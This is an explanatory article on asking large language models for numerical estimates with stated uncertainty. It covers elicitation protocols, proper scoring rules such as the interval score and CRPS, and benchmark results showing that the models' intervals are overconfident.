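# Large language models as estimators of unknown quantities: accuracy and stated uncertainty

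## How a number with uncertainty is asked for and scored

Expert elicitation means asking a knowledgeable person to estimate an unknown quantity in a form that can be used in statistical analysis. Statisticians, risk analysts and drug developers use it when they need a number that has not been measured well enough, or at all. In recent years researchers have asked large language models the same kind of question, partly because structured interviews with human experts are slow and expensive.

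A cardiologist who is asked "What percentage of US adults aged 30 to 44 have hypertension?" might reply "about 30%". (The hypertension figures in this section are invented for illustration.) That reply is a point estimate, or single best guess. A health planner can't do much with it alone, because 30% give or take 2 points and 30% give or take 20 points call for different plans. A complete answer adds a lower bound, an upper bound and the probability that the true value lies between them: "30%, and I am 95% sure that it is between 20% and 40%". A model can give the same answer as three numbers (30, 20, 40) if the prompt has already fixed the probability at 95%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 questions on personality, health and jobs to eleven models in this format.

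The question also has to be complete. A question about high blood pressure, for example, has to specify the threshold, the year, and whether people whose medication keeps their pressure down still count. A human expert would ask about missing details, and models sometimes do too. Most of the unusable replies that Hobor and colleagues received were requests for clarification or more information. Their software marked these replies as invalid because it looked for three numbers, but the researchers consider such a reply appropriate when the model has little information.

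### Why analysts ask, and what they ask of human experts

Much of the demand comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst combines a prior (a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data) with data to get a posterior. The prior can decide the result when data are scarce, but hardly matters when they are plentiful. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, describe elicitation as turning a domain expert's knowledge into such a prior, while an analyst runs the interview and does the mathematics. They distinguish this from elicitation for a decision, where the expert's distribution goes straight into a decision model. A badly overconfident answer does more damage there because no data follow to correct it.

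Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, bring in the expert after the analysts have chosen a model, gathered the data and literature, and identified the missing inputs. Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, a paper on a software package for elicitation, divide the work that follows into four stages: setting up, questioning the expert, fitting a distribution to the replies, and checking that distribution with the expert, which may require returning to an earlier stage. They also distinguish questions about the parameters of a statistical model from questions about quantities an expert can observe. For example, a cardiologist can say how many patients out of a hundred will have high blood pressure, but may have no useful opinion about a regression coefficient.

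Human experts usually answer such questions under a protocol. One is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a group procedure led by a trained facilitator, who teaches the experts how to express probabilities and may run them through a toy problem. Each expert then gives a judgement without knowing what the others think, a step that *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes as masked. Some groups state quartiles, while others use the "roulette" method, in which each expert places chips in bins to form a histogram. The analyst fits a distribution to each expert's answers, the experts discuss why they differ, and the group tries to agree on one distribution. Groups often can't agree, and according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the facilitator then asks for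 the view of a "rational impartial observer" who has heard the whole discussion and seen all the evidence.

The Delphi method works in rounds. Experts state their quartiles, receive anonymised feedback from the other participants, and revise their answers (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024, *Had enough of experts?*). The anonymity makes it harder for a dominant personality to sway the group.

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts and weights them by their scores, rather than seeking consensus. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity. The analyst mixes the questions of interest with "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. Seed questions should come from the same field and have the same format as the real ones. Cooke originally advised using eight to ten; Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 in a typical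 one-day workshop. The analyst scores each expert's seed answers for calibration (whether the true values fall between the percentiles about as often as they should) and information (how concentrated the expert's distributions are). The product of the two scores is the expert's weight when the analyst averages the distributions. An expert whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets a weight of zero.

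Most experiments with language models reduce this process to a single prompt, with no training, discussion or revision. Selby and colleagues, for example, had each model answer alone and without worked examples. The idea of seed questions has carried over better, since nearly every test of a model's intervals uses questions with known answers.

### Uncertainty, variation and sampling error

Suppose the unknown quantity is the average weight of US adults with diabetes. Three different spreads can be given around that average, and a model can return any of them if the prompt is loosely worded.

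In an illustrative population where individual weights have a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 20 kg, the middle 95% of people lie within about 39 kg of the average. A survey of 400 randomly chosen people would estimate that average with a standard error of 20/√400 = 1 kg, giving a 95% margin of error of about 2 kg. An estimator who has not seen the survey and works from general knowledge might be unsure of the average by 8 kg either way. Elicitation is meant to capture this last uncertainty. An estimator who reports the 39 kg instead will look very cautious, and one who remembers the margin of error from a published survey and attaches it to a guess will look reckless, even if both have the same best guess.

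Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this mistake in *OPENESTIMATE*, a benchmark of 178 statistics about health, jobs and company finance. Their prompts tell the model to express uncertainty about "the population-level parameter, not the variation across individual observations". But two of their three prompt designs include sample answers, and some of these confuse the two. One gives the average revenue of small businesses in a region as 250 thousand dollars with a standard deviation of 150 thousand, and justifies the spread by variation across industries. Another justifies a wide upper range for an average home price by pointing to higher prices in desirable areas. These are mainly reasons why individual businesses or homes differ, and much weaker reasons to be unsure of the average. A model that imitated these samples could widen its intervals for the wrong reason.

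Sampling error also affects scoring, because the "true" value in these tests is usually itself a survey estimate. Hobor and colleagues dropped subgroups with too few respondents, giving 500 as an example of a minimum. Even with a simple random sample of 500 people, an estimated share of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. This error matters a good deal for an interval 2 points wide, which could contain the population value and still miss the survey's figure, but little for one 20 points wide. Renda and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their benchmark.

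Statisticians have separate names for the intervals that go with these spreads:

- A credible interval expresses a belief. The estimator holds that the true value lies inside it with the stated probability.
- A confidence interval comes from a sample, by a procedure that would capture the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure and not any one interval.
- A prediction interval is a range for a value not yet observed, such as next year's inflation or the weight of the next patient through the door.

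The interval for that next patient has to allow for both differences between people and uncertainty about the average. With the figures above, it would extend about 40 kg in each direction.

A model that answers from what it learned in training has no sample to calculate from, so its interval can only be a credible interval. Prompts often call it a confidence interval anyway. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" and analysed the replies as credible intervals. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, also asked for confidence intervals, on order-of-magnitude puzzles, and acknowledge in an appendix that they want credible intervals. It is unclear how much the label affects a model's answers. In published text, a "confidence interval" typically accompanies a survey result and is narrow, so the term might lead models to give narrower intervals,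 but neither paper tests this. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, use "prediction interval" in the strict sense, for questions about events that had not happened when the models' training data ended.

### Three formats for one belief

The simplest format is a best guess with a lower and an upper bound. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show the shape of the estimator's probability distribution, or whether the estimator put equal probability above and below the interval, as most scoring formulas assume.

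A set of quantiles gives more of the distribution's shape. One of the prompts used by Renda and colleagues asks for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A 95th percentile of 38 means that the estimator assigns a 5% probability to the true value being above 38. Hanea and Nane describe how users of the classical model turn three percentiles into a full distribution with as few extra assumptions as possible. These users spread 45% of the probability evenly between the 5th and 50th percentiles and 45% evenly between the 50th and 95th. They spread the remaining 10% over a slightly extended range, with 5% at each end. Fitting a smooth curve instead is common, but it adds information that the expert didn't give and might not agree with.

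In the third format, the estimator names a family of distributions and supplies its parameters. In experiments by Renda and colleagues, the models chose among the normal, lognormal and beta distributions. The normal distribution is a symmetric bell curve. The lognormal covers positive quantities with a long upper tail, such as company valuations. The beta covers proportions, which lie between 0 and 1.

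Here is one belief about the hypertension share, with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points, in each family:

| Family | Parameters | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | mean 30, standard deviation 5 | 21.8 to 38.2 |
| Lognormal | μ = 3.388, σ = 0.166 | 22.5 to 38.9 |
| Beta | α = 24.9, β = 58.1 | 22.0 to 38.5 |

In the normal version, the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations from the mean, the quartiles 0.674, and the ends of a 95% interval 1.96. With a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, the five quantiles are therefore 21.8, 26.6, 30, 33.4 and 38.2, and the three-number answer at 95% is 30, 20.2, 39.8. In the beta version, the two parameters add up to m(1 − m)/s² − 1, where m is the mean and s the standard deviation, both as proportions. The sum is 0.21/0.0025 − 1 = 83, and the first parameter is 30% of that, or 24.9.

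The choice of distribution family makes almost no difference when the belief is this tight, but it matters when the uncertainty is large compared with the estimate. Consider a lognormal belief about average company funding, with a median of 30 million dollars and σ = 0.5. The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 80 million. The most likely value is about 23 million and the mean is about 34 million, so "best guess" could refer to either of these or to the median. One prompt in OPENESTIMATE uses the phrase "best guess (mean)" and then describes it as the most likely value. The mean and the most likely value are the same for a normal distribution, but here they differ by about 11 million dollars.

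Estimators can also make a cruder error with the lognormal. Its μ is the logarithm of the median, so an estimator whose median is 30 dollars has to write μ = 3.4. Writing μ = 30 implies a median of about 10 trillion dollars. Renda and colleagues give this example in their prompt as a mistake to avoid. A wildly wrong answer in this format may come from a conversion mistake, not from what the model knows about the subject, which is one reason to be careful when comparing results across formats.

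Epstein and colleagues use a coarser version of the three-number format for quantities that can be almost any size. The model gives two whole numbers, L and U, and its interval runs from 10^L to 10^U. For the weight in pounds of all the ants on Earth, L = 10 and U = 12 would mean between ten billion and a trillion. The benchmark's answer is 11, or a hundred billion pounds.

Some researchers skip the written answer. To produce text, a model gives every possible next fragment a score, called a logit, which can be converted into a probability. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) uses logits to build a prior for the correlation between two variables, without asking the model for a mean or standard deviation. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict.

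### Scoring the best guess

The obvious way to score a point estimate is by its distance from the truth. Hobor and colleagues report the median absolute percentage error. They divide each error by the true value, ignore the sign, and take the median. If five estimates are off by 10%, 20%, 25%, 80% and 400%, the median is 25% and the mean is 107%, so the median limits the effect of one very large error but also hides it. A small miss can also be a large percentage error when the true value is small. Guessing 4% when the truth is 2% counts as a 100% error, although the guess is only 2 percentage points off. And for a positive quantity, an underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, while an overestimate has no limit, so the measure favors estimators who guess low.

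Renda and colleagues divide the model's average error by the average error an analyst would make after looking at five random members of the group in question (five patients, five job postings). A ratio below 1 means that the model's estimates are, on average, more accurate than estimates based on five data points.

### Scoring the interval

Coverage is the share of questions on which the interval contains the true value. If an estimator gives 95% intervals on 400 questions, about 380 of them should contain the truth. These studies call an estimator overconfident when its coverage is well below the stated level (the nominal level). Coverage also varies somewhat by chance. A perfectly calibrated estimator would land within about 2 points of 95% most of the time on 400 independent questions, and within about 9 points on 25.

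Coverage alone is easy to game. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the answer. Someone can also get coverage at or very close to 90% without knowing anything about the questions, by answering nine out of ten percentage questions with "0 to 100" and the tenth with "exactly 0".

Researchers also measure sharpness, the narrowness of the intervals. Hobor and colleagues divide the interval's width by the point estimate, which gives 20/30 = 0.67 for an estimate of 30 with an interval from 20 to 40. They call the result relative sharpness, which is slightly confusing because a higher figure means a wider interval. Sharpness is useful only when coverage is adequate, because a very narrow interval in the wrong place is worse than a wide one.

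The interval score puts both into one number, and lower is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out as a width plus a penalty:

score = (upper − lower) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside)

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, so for a 90% interval it is 0.10 and the multiplier 2/α is 20. Suppose one estimator gives 20 to 30 as a 90% interval for the hypertension share, another gives 10 to 40, and the truth is 35. The narrow interval gets a penalty of 10 for its width plus 20 × 5 for missing by 5 points, or 110 in total. The wide interval gets 30 for its width alone. If the truth were 25, the penalties would be 10 and 30. If every miss by the narrow interval were by 5 points, it would have the lower average penalty as long as it missed on fewer than one question in five. The multiplier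 rises with the stated confidence, to 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%, so a miss at 99% adds a very large penalty.

The multiplier is chosen so that estimators get the best expected score by giving their honest interval. Scores with this property are called proper. Suppose an estimator considers raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one point. The extra width always adds one point to the score, where lower is better, but the change saves 20 points whenever the truth lies above the new end. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score until the estimator sees only a 5% chance of a truth above it. The same reasoning fixes the lower end. Giving nine empty answers and one absurd one does badly under this score. If every truth were 35, that strategy would average (9 × 100 + 20 × 35)/10 = 160 points per question, while an estimator who knew nothing and admitted it by answering 5 to 95 every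 time would average 90.

The plain interval score is measured in the units of the quantity being estimated, so on a benchmark that mixes death tolls in the hundreds with budgets in the billions, the budgets dominate the total. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore apply the same formula to the logarithms of the bounds and the truth, which makes the score depend on ratios instead of differences. With a truth of 35, the interval from 20 to 30 then scores 0.41 + 20 × 0.154, or about 3.5, against 1.4 for the interval from 10 to 40. Epstein and colleagues also define their score on a logarithmic scale, and prove that an honest interval minimises it. However, logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers.

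### Scoring a whole distribution

When the answer is a full distribution, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Pick any threshold, say 33%. The estimator's distribution gives some probability that the true value is at or below 33%, and in fact it either is or isn't. Take the gap between that probability and the fact (1 or 0), square it, and add up the squares over all possible thresholds:

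CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the estimator's probability that the value is at most x, y is the truth, and the second term equals 1 when x is at or above y and 0 otherwise. A lower score is again better, and the score has the same units as the quantity. For a bare point estimate, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it can score estimators with and without stated uncertainty on the same scale.

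If the belief is again centred on 30% and the truth is 35%, an estimate with no uncertainty has a CRPS of 5.0, where lower is better. A normal distribution scores 4.4 with a standard deviation of 1 point, 3.0 with 5 points and 5.2 with 20 points, so the widest distribution scores about as badly as no uncertainty. Renda and colleagues report the CRPS as a ratio to the score of the same five-observation baseline.

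Epidemic forecasters often give more than a single interval but less than a full distribution. Teams submitting to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research groups, gave a median and eleven intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%. The weighted interval score averages the interval scores at these levels and the error of the median. Bracher and colleagues show that with suitable weights it comes close to the CRPS. According to *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, the weighted interval score is now the de facto standard in that field.

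Hobor and colleagues instead use the negative log-likelihood, which depends on how probable the true value was under the estimator's distribution. It gives no credit for assigning probability to values near the true one. Bracher and colleagues show how this can change which forecast scores better. One forecast of a case count has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, and the outcome is 190. The first forecast does better on the logarithmic measure because its longer tail made 190 a little less improbable, but the second does better on the weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its predicted values were closer to 190. The second forecast was arguably more useful for a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

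Finally, some measures assess only calibration, but in more detail than coverage does. Renda and colleagues divide each distribution at its quartiles and count how many true values fall in each quarter. A calibrated estimator gets 25% in each, and an excess in the lowest quarter means that the estimates are too high. Cooke's calibration score uses the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which should split the true values 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a split at least as far from those proportions by chance. With ten seed questions, the best possible split is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which scores 0.83. A split of 3, 2, 2 and 3, with six true values outside the 90% intervals, scores about 0.002. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into small differences between scores, and treat 0.05 as a rough pass mark, which most individual experts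 in past studies failed to reach.

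## Tests on population statistics whose true values are known

Testing a model's stated uncertainty requires questions whose answers the researchers know but the model has not learned. Such questions are hard to find because language models are trained on so much of what people have published. A model asked for the overall diabetes rate in the United States may reproduce the figure from its training text, and a narrow interval around that figure reveals little about how the model handles a quantity it must estimate. Forecasting questions avoid this problem only until the events happen and the answers enter the training text of later models.

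Two groups of researchers instead used derived statistics, which they computed from raw data for a particular subgroup and which probably nobody has published. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury is within a certain range. Anyone with the survey data can calculate it, so the answer is known. A well-informed estimator can also get reasonably close without the data by starting from the average weight of all adults and adjusting for diabetes.

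### How OPENESTIMATE draws its questions

Renda and colleagues took their 178 statistics from three datasets. Glassdoor, an employment site, supplied job postings (43 statistics), and PitchBook, a database of company finance, supplied funding records (61). The other 74 come from the 2017–2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey that combines interviews with physical examinations. For each dataset, a program follows these steps:

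1. Choose a number of conditions, from zero to three, and pick that many attributes at random, with values that occur in the data. Two conditions might be "has a diabetes diagnosis" and "is over 40".
2. Keep only the rows that meet every condition. If too few rows remain, start again.
3. Average the quantity of interest, such as weight, over those rows, and calculate the standard error of the average.
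4. Compare this average with the average over the whole dataset. Keep the statistic if the two differ by at least 5% and by more than the standard error, and if the combination of attributes is new.
5. Repeat until there are enough statistics with that number of conditions.

In an invented example, adults in the survey weigh 83 kg on average, and those over 40 with diabetes weigh 92 kg, with a standard error of 1.5 kg. The 9 kg difference is more than 5% of the overall average and more than the standard error, so the statistic goes into the benchmark. A subgroup averaging 84 kg would not qualify. Nineteen of the 178 statistics have no conditions and describe a whole dataset, so step 4 can't apply to them. Another 53 have one condition, 60 have two and 46 have three.

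The minimum difference makes the test harder. Without it, an estimator who knew only the overall average could do well on many subgroups by repeating that number, which now misses every subgroup by roughly 5% or more. But a small subgroup can also differ from the overall average by chance. About a third of subgroups with no real difference would meet the one-standard-error requirement, though they would still have to pass the 5% test. Some of the benchmark's "true" values are therefore probably further from the overall average than the real population values are, which makes a sensible estimator score a little less accurately.

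In October 2025, Renda and colleagues posted results for six models from 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, Qwen3-235B from Alibaba, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, misread the units so badly that its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the others', and the researchers left it out of most of their analysis.

### An error measured in observations

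Errors in kilograms, dollars and percentages can't be meaningfully averaged, so the researchers compare each model's error with that of an estimate from five random members of the subgroup. Their main result is that a model's prior is about as accurate as an estimate from five samples of the underlying data.

In the illustrative population used earlier, individual weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg. The average weight in a sample of five people has a standard error of 20/√5 = 8.9 kg, and misses the population average by about 7 kg on average. A model whose guesses also miss by about 7 kg is as accurate as a sample of five. To be as accurate as a sample of twenty, it would have to halve its error, because a sample's error shrinks with the square root of its size.

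The table shows how often the prior from o4-mini was closer to the truth than an estimate from a sample:

| Dataset | 5 observations | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| PitchBook | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| NHANES | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |

By this measure, "about five" is an average of very different results. On health questions, o4-mini was worth between 10 and 20 observations, the range in which its win rate crosses 50%. On job postings, it was worth fewer than five. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that o4-mini has better information about health than about jobs, because postings in the same category may resemble each other. If they do, five of them already give a good estimate, which is harder for the model to beat.

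The PitchBook row has no crossing point, which is odd because thirty observations should be much harder to beat than five. The likely reason is that a few companies raise enormous sums. Suppose 49 of the 50 companies in a sector raised 10 million dollars each and the fiftieth raised a billion, so that the average is 29.8 million. A sample of five usually misses the billion-dollar company and gives an estimate of 10 million, but when it includes that company the estimate is more than 200 million. The average error is about 36 million. With a sample of thirty, it is still about 22 million, which is worse than guessing 50 million without any data. The flat row also suggests that o4-mini's guesses about company finance were mostly either fairly close or very far off.

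The five-observation baseline is also weak on rare conditions. For proportions, the researchers combine the five observations with a flat prior, which treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The estimate is then (k + 1)/7, where k is the number of people in the sample who have the condition. Even if none of the five has it, the estimate is 14%. A model that gives a low percentage for a rare disease will easily be more accurate than this, and so would most adults.

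Win rates also ignore the size of the errors. On average absolute error, most models did no better than five observations and some did significantly worse. Apart from the larger Llama, which was weaker, the models differed little. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives a similar picture. As ratios to the five-observation baseline, figures above 1 are worse than the baseline:

| Model | Glassdoor | NHANES | PitchBook |
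|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.56 | 2.76 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.56 | 19.17 | 2.74 |

On NHANES, o4-mini's guess was better than the baseline's on three questions out of four, but its score was slightly worse. This can happen when its guesses on the remaining questions are much worse than the baseline's, or when its stated distributions are too narrow.

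### How a prior that loses alone can still help

Renda and colleagues also updated o4-mini's prior with the same small sample and checked whether the result was closer to the truth than the sample combined with a flat prior. On Glassdoor, where the prior alone had been less accurate than five observations 63% of the time, the updated prior was more accurate than the flat-prior estimate 71% of the time.

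The reason is that the model and the sample make different mistakes, which partly cancel. For a normal prior and normally distributed data, the posterior mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = w × (prior mean) + (1 − w) × (sample mean), with w = V/(V + s²)

Here s is the model's stated standard deviation, and V is the sample's squared standard error. In the weight example, V is 20²/5 = 80. Suppose the model's guess is typically off by 12 kg, compared with 8.9 kg for the sample, and its stated s matches that error at 12. The prior then gets a weight of 0.36, and the combined estimate is typically off by 7.2 kg, which is better than either alone.

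An overconfident prior can undo this. If the same model states a standard deviation of 2 kg, its guess gets 95% of the weight and the combined error is 11.4 kg, so the analyst would have done better to ignore the model. With independent errors, the combination beats the sample alone whenever

s² > (E² − V)/2,

where E is the model's typical error. In the example the model has to state at least 5.7 kg, a bit less than half of its real error. A 95% interval built from that figure would contain the truth only about 64% of the time. So a fairly overconfident prior can still improve the estimate when data are scarce. The requirement becomes stricter as data accumulate. With 30 people the model would have to state at least 8.1 kg, although by then the prior also has less to add.

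In the experiment, the advantage on NHANES shrank as expected, from 70% of comparisons with five observations to 50% with thirty. On Glassdoor it stayed at about 70%. On PitchBook it grew from 70% to 82%, perhaps because even a loose prior can correct a sample that happened to include or miss a giant company. These figures somewhat overstate the value of the models' priors, since the alternative was a flat prior. An analyst who knows anything about the subject would start from a better one, and Renda and colleagues did not test the models' priors against an informed person's.

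### Where the true values fell

In every domain, more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of each model's stated distributions, so the estimates tended to be too high. On PitchBook, more than a quarter also fell in the highest quarter, so the models erred in both directions.

The researchers also counted how many true values lay within a given number of standard deviations of the model's mean. For a calibrated normal distribution, about 95% should lie within two standard deviations. The best models were moderately overconfident. On Glassdoor and NHANES, more than 80% of the true values lay within two standard deviations, but on PitchBook it took three to reach 80%.

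If wide distributions reliably signaled larger errors, an analyst could use the confident answers and check the others. To test this, Renda and colleagues ranked each model's answers by stated uncertainty and by error, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Greater uncertainty went with larger errors on NHANES, but did not reliably do so on Glassdoor (job postings) or PitchBook (company finance). The relationship depended more on the dataset than on the model. Overall confidence also varied by dataset. The models were less accurate than the five-observation baseline on both Glassdoor and PitchBook. They were still about as confident as the baseline on Glassdoor, and more confident than it on PitchBook.

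Changing the system prompt or the amount of reasoning made little difference to these results. The question format did affect calibration, as a later section describes.

### Four hundred questions for eleven models

Hobor and colleagues published a similar test in April 2026, on models mostly from the second half of 2025. They wrote question templates for four datasets, listed every valid way of filling them in, dropped subgroups with too few respondents, and picked 100 questions at random from each dataset. Two of the datasets, NHANES and Glassdoor, also appear in OPENESTIMATE. The other two are scores on the "Big Five" personality traits and country-level health statistics from the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration. A typical question is what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness.

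Some of the 400 answers may have been in the models' training data, which should have made the test easier. One question is about the percentage of Americans who said in 2017–2018 that they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, which is close to a standard published figure. Anyone can also download the NCD collaboration's figures by country, sex and year.

These are the results at the highest reasoning effort. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat have no such setting and served as controls.

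| Model | Unusable answers | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.2% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 14.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.8% | 91.0% |

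An error of 23% means answering 23% or 37% when the truth is 30%, which would be good enough for some purposes. Hobor and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate, but they had to infer model sizes from each company's product range because the companies don't publish them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's result at the bottom of the table is strange, however. Its error was 82% or more on half of the questions it answered, which for a true share of 30% means answering about 5% or less, or about 55% or more. GPT-4.1, an older model with no reasoning step, had less than half its error. Rare traits account for some of this, since it is easy to be off by 80% when the true share is 2%. Mistaken units could account for more. A model that writes 0.3 for 30% gets an error of 99%, and its reply would still pass the extraction step that the paper describes, which checks for three numbers. Renda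 and colleagues had to exclude a model for mistakes of this kind. That it happened here is a guess, but it would be worth checking before anyone concludes that a mid-sized model contains almost no information about population statistics.

All the models were severely overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. The controls were about as overconfident as the rest, so the reasoning step is unlikely to be the cause. Sampling error in the "true" values can't explain much of the overconfidence either. For a share of 30% among 500 respondents, the standard error is about 2 points, while even the accurate models were typically off by 6 or 7 points.

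Claude Opus 4.5 had a coverage of 42.6%, against 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference in accuracy is enough to explain this gap, so the gap doesn't show that Opus is better at estimating its own uncertainty. Haiku's median error was four times Opus's. If both models gave intervals of the same relative width, and their errors followed a bell curve, a coverage of 42.6% for Opus would imply about 11% for Haiku. An estimator with errors four times as large should give intervals four times as wide, and Haiku does not seem to have done so.

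### Low guesses about common conditions

On questions about percentages, Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with a baseline that always answers 50%. The models were closer to the true value on 88.9% of the Big Five questions, 69.6% of the NCD questions, 65.7% of the Glassdoor questions and 60.9% of the NHANES questions. The researchers take this to mean that the models are strong on commonly discussed topics and weak on specialised health data.

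The comparison can't quite support that reading, because its difficulty depends on the true value. When the truth is 10%, any guess between 0% and 50% beats the constant answer of 50%, but when it is 60%, only guesses between 50% and 70% do. Few people are "extremely high" in any trait, so the constant answer was probably easy to beat on the Big Five questions without any knowledge of personality research. The same problem affects the researchers' contrast between rare and common health conditions. The models beat the constant answer 97.5% of the time when the true share was under 20%, and 57.8% of the time when it was over 50%. They would do better on rare conditions even if their estimates were equally accurate for both.

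The medians are better evidence. On the NHANES percentages, the median guess was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. The researchers call this an anchoring bias, in which the models tend to default to low percentages when uncertain about a health statistic, as if the condition were uncommon. This is plausible, since many things health surveys measure, such as having ever smoked 100 cigarettes, are much more common than serious diseases. Answers in the wrong unit would also lower the median.

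OPENESTIMATE found the opposite, with estimates that were too high in every domain, including NHANES from the same years. Both results could be right, because Hobor and colleagues found low guesses on percentages, whereas OPENESTIMATE's health questions also include averages such as weight and total cholesterol. But neither result alone is enough reason to correct a model's health estimates upwards or downwards.

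### Subgroups and overall averages

A model can get a subgroup's figure wrong because it doesn't know the overall figure or because it doesn't know how the subgroup differs. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) partly separates these two causes. It uses 169 tasks built from ten US datasets on subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. A typical question asks for the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, and the model picks one of 22 answers: 0%, 100%, or a band 5 points wide. The paper tests only these best guesses, without uncertainty intervals.

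A score of 0 means the answers were no better than uninformed guessing, such as giving every possible answer the same probability. A score of 100 means they were statistically indistinguishable from the survey. The best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored 41 on questions with one condition, such as age, and 33 on questions with two to five. The researchers also tried asking about a single person ("Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?") and using the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" to estimate the share. The best scores with this method were 22 and 17.

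GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on 63 of the harder tasks, but both scored below 46, the score from giving the overall population share for every subgroup. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because this baseline uses the correct overall share from the data, while the models have to recall it. Still, an analyst who already had the overall share would have done better, on average, to use it for every subgroup than to ask either model about each one.

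The scores were highest on arrests, degrees, occupations and census questions, and government agencies publish detailed tables for the first three on their websites. That looks like recall, which the use of derived statistics should prevent. Plečko and colleagues found no signs of memorised questions, but they checked only indirectly, by testing whether performance varied with the entropy of the question.

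### When a model doesn't answer

In the test by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek-Reasoner had a median error of 5.9% at the lowest reasoning effort, by far the best in the study. But it gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the 400 questions, so the 5.9% covers only about 45 of them. At medium effort, 14.5% of the answers were unusable and the median error was 25.7%. At high effort, the model answered every question, with a median error of 24.2%.

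The researchers had limited the model to 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning at low effort, and it left most questions unanswered because it reached that limit, not because it refused. The questions it did answer presumably needed little thought, so they were likely the easy ones. Gemini 3 Pro shows the same effect on a smaller scale. At low effort, it left 21.5% of the questions without a usable answer and had an error of 15.9%. At high effort, it gave usable answers to all of them and had an error of 20.9%. Its median negative log-likelihood (lower is better) rose from 4.4 to 130. Anyone who looked only at these scores would conclude that more reasoning made Gemini much worse.

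Missing answers also affect the ranking of models. GPT-5.2 at high effort appears slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 (37.3% against 38.7%), but it left out 13% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 answered all of them. If the missing questions were harder than average, GPT-4.1 may be at least as accurate. Haiku left out about a quarter, so it could trail Opus by more than the table shows.

When two models answer different sets of questions, the usual remedy is to compare them only on the questions both answered. Hobor and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with web search, but not in their main results. This makes the comparison fair but ignores the value of knowing when to decline. A request for a missing definition can help the analyst, but a table that counts it as "invalid" along with empty replies from models that ran out of tokens can't show which models decline for good reasons.

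### Why the two coverage figures differ so much

OPENESTIMATE measures how often true values fall within two standard deviations of a model's estimate, which is nearly the same as measuring the coverage of a 95% interval. Its best models reached more than 80% on two datasets, while no model in the later study got above 44%. Both studies found overconfidence, but only the amount those best models showed on the two datasets is tolerable for many purposes.

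The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap. Renda and colleagues asked explicitly for uncertainty about the population average, while Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval", a term usually used for a survey's sampling error. A model that followed this usage would guess a value and attach a survey's margin of error.

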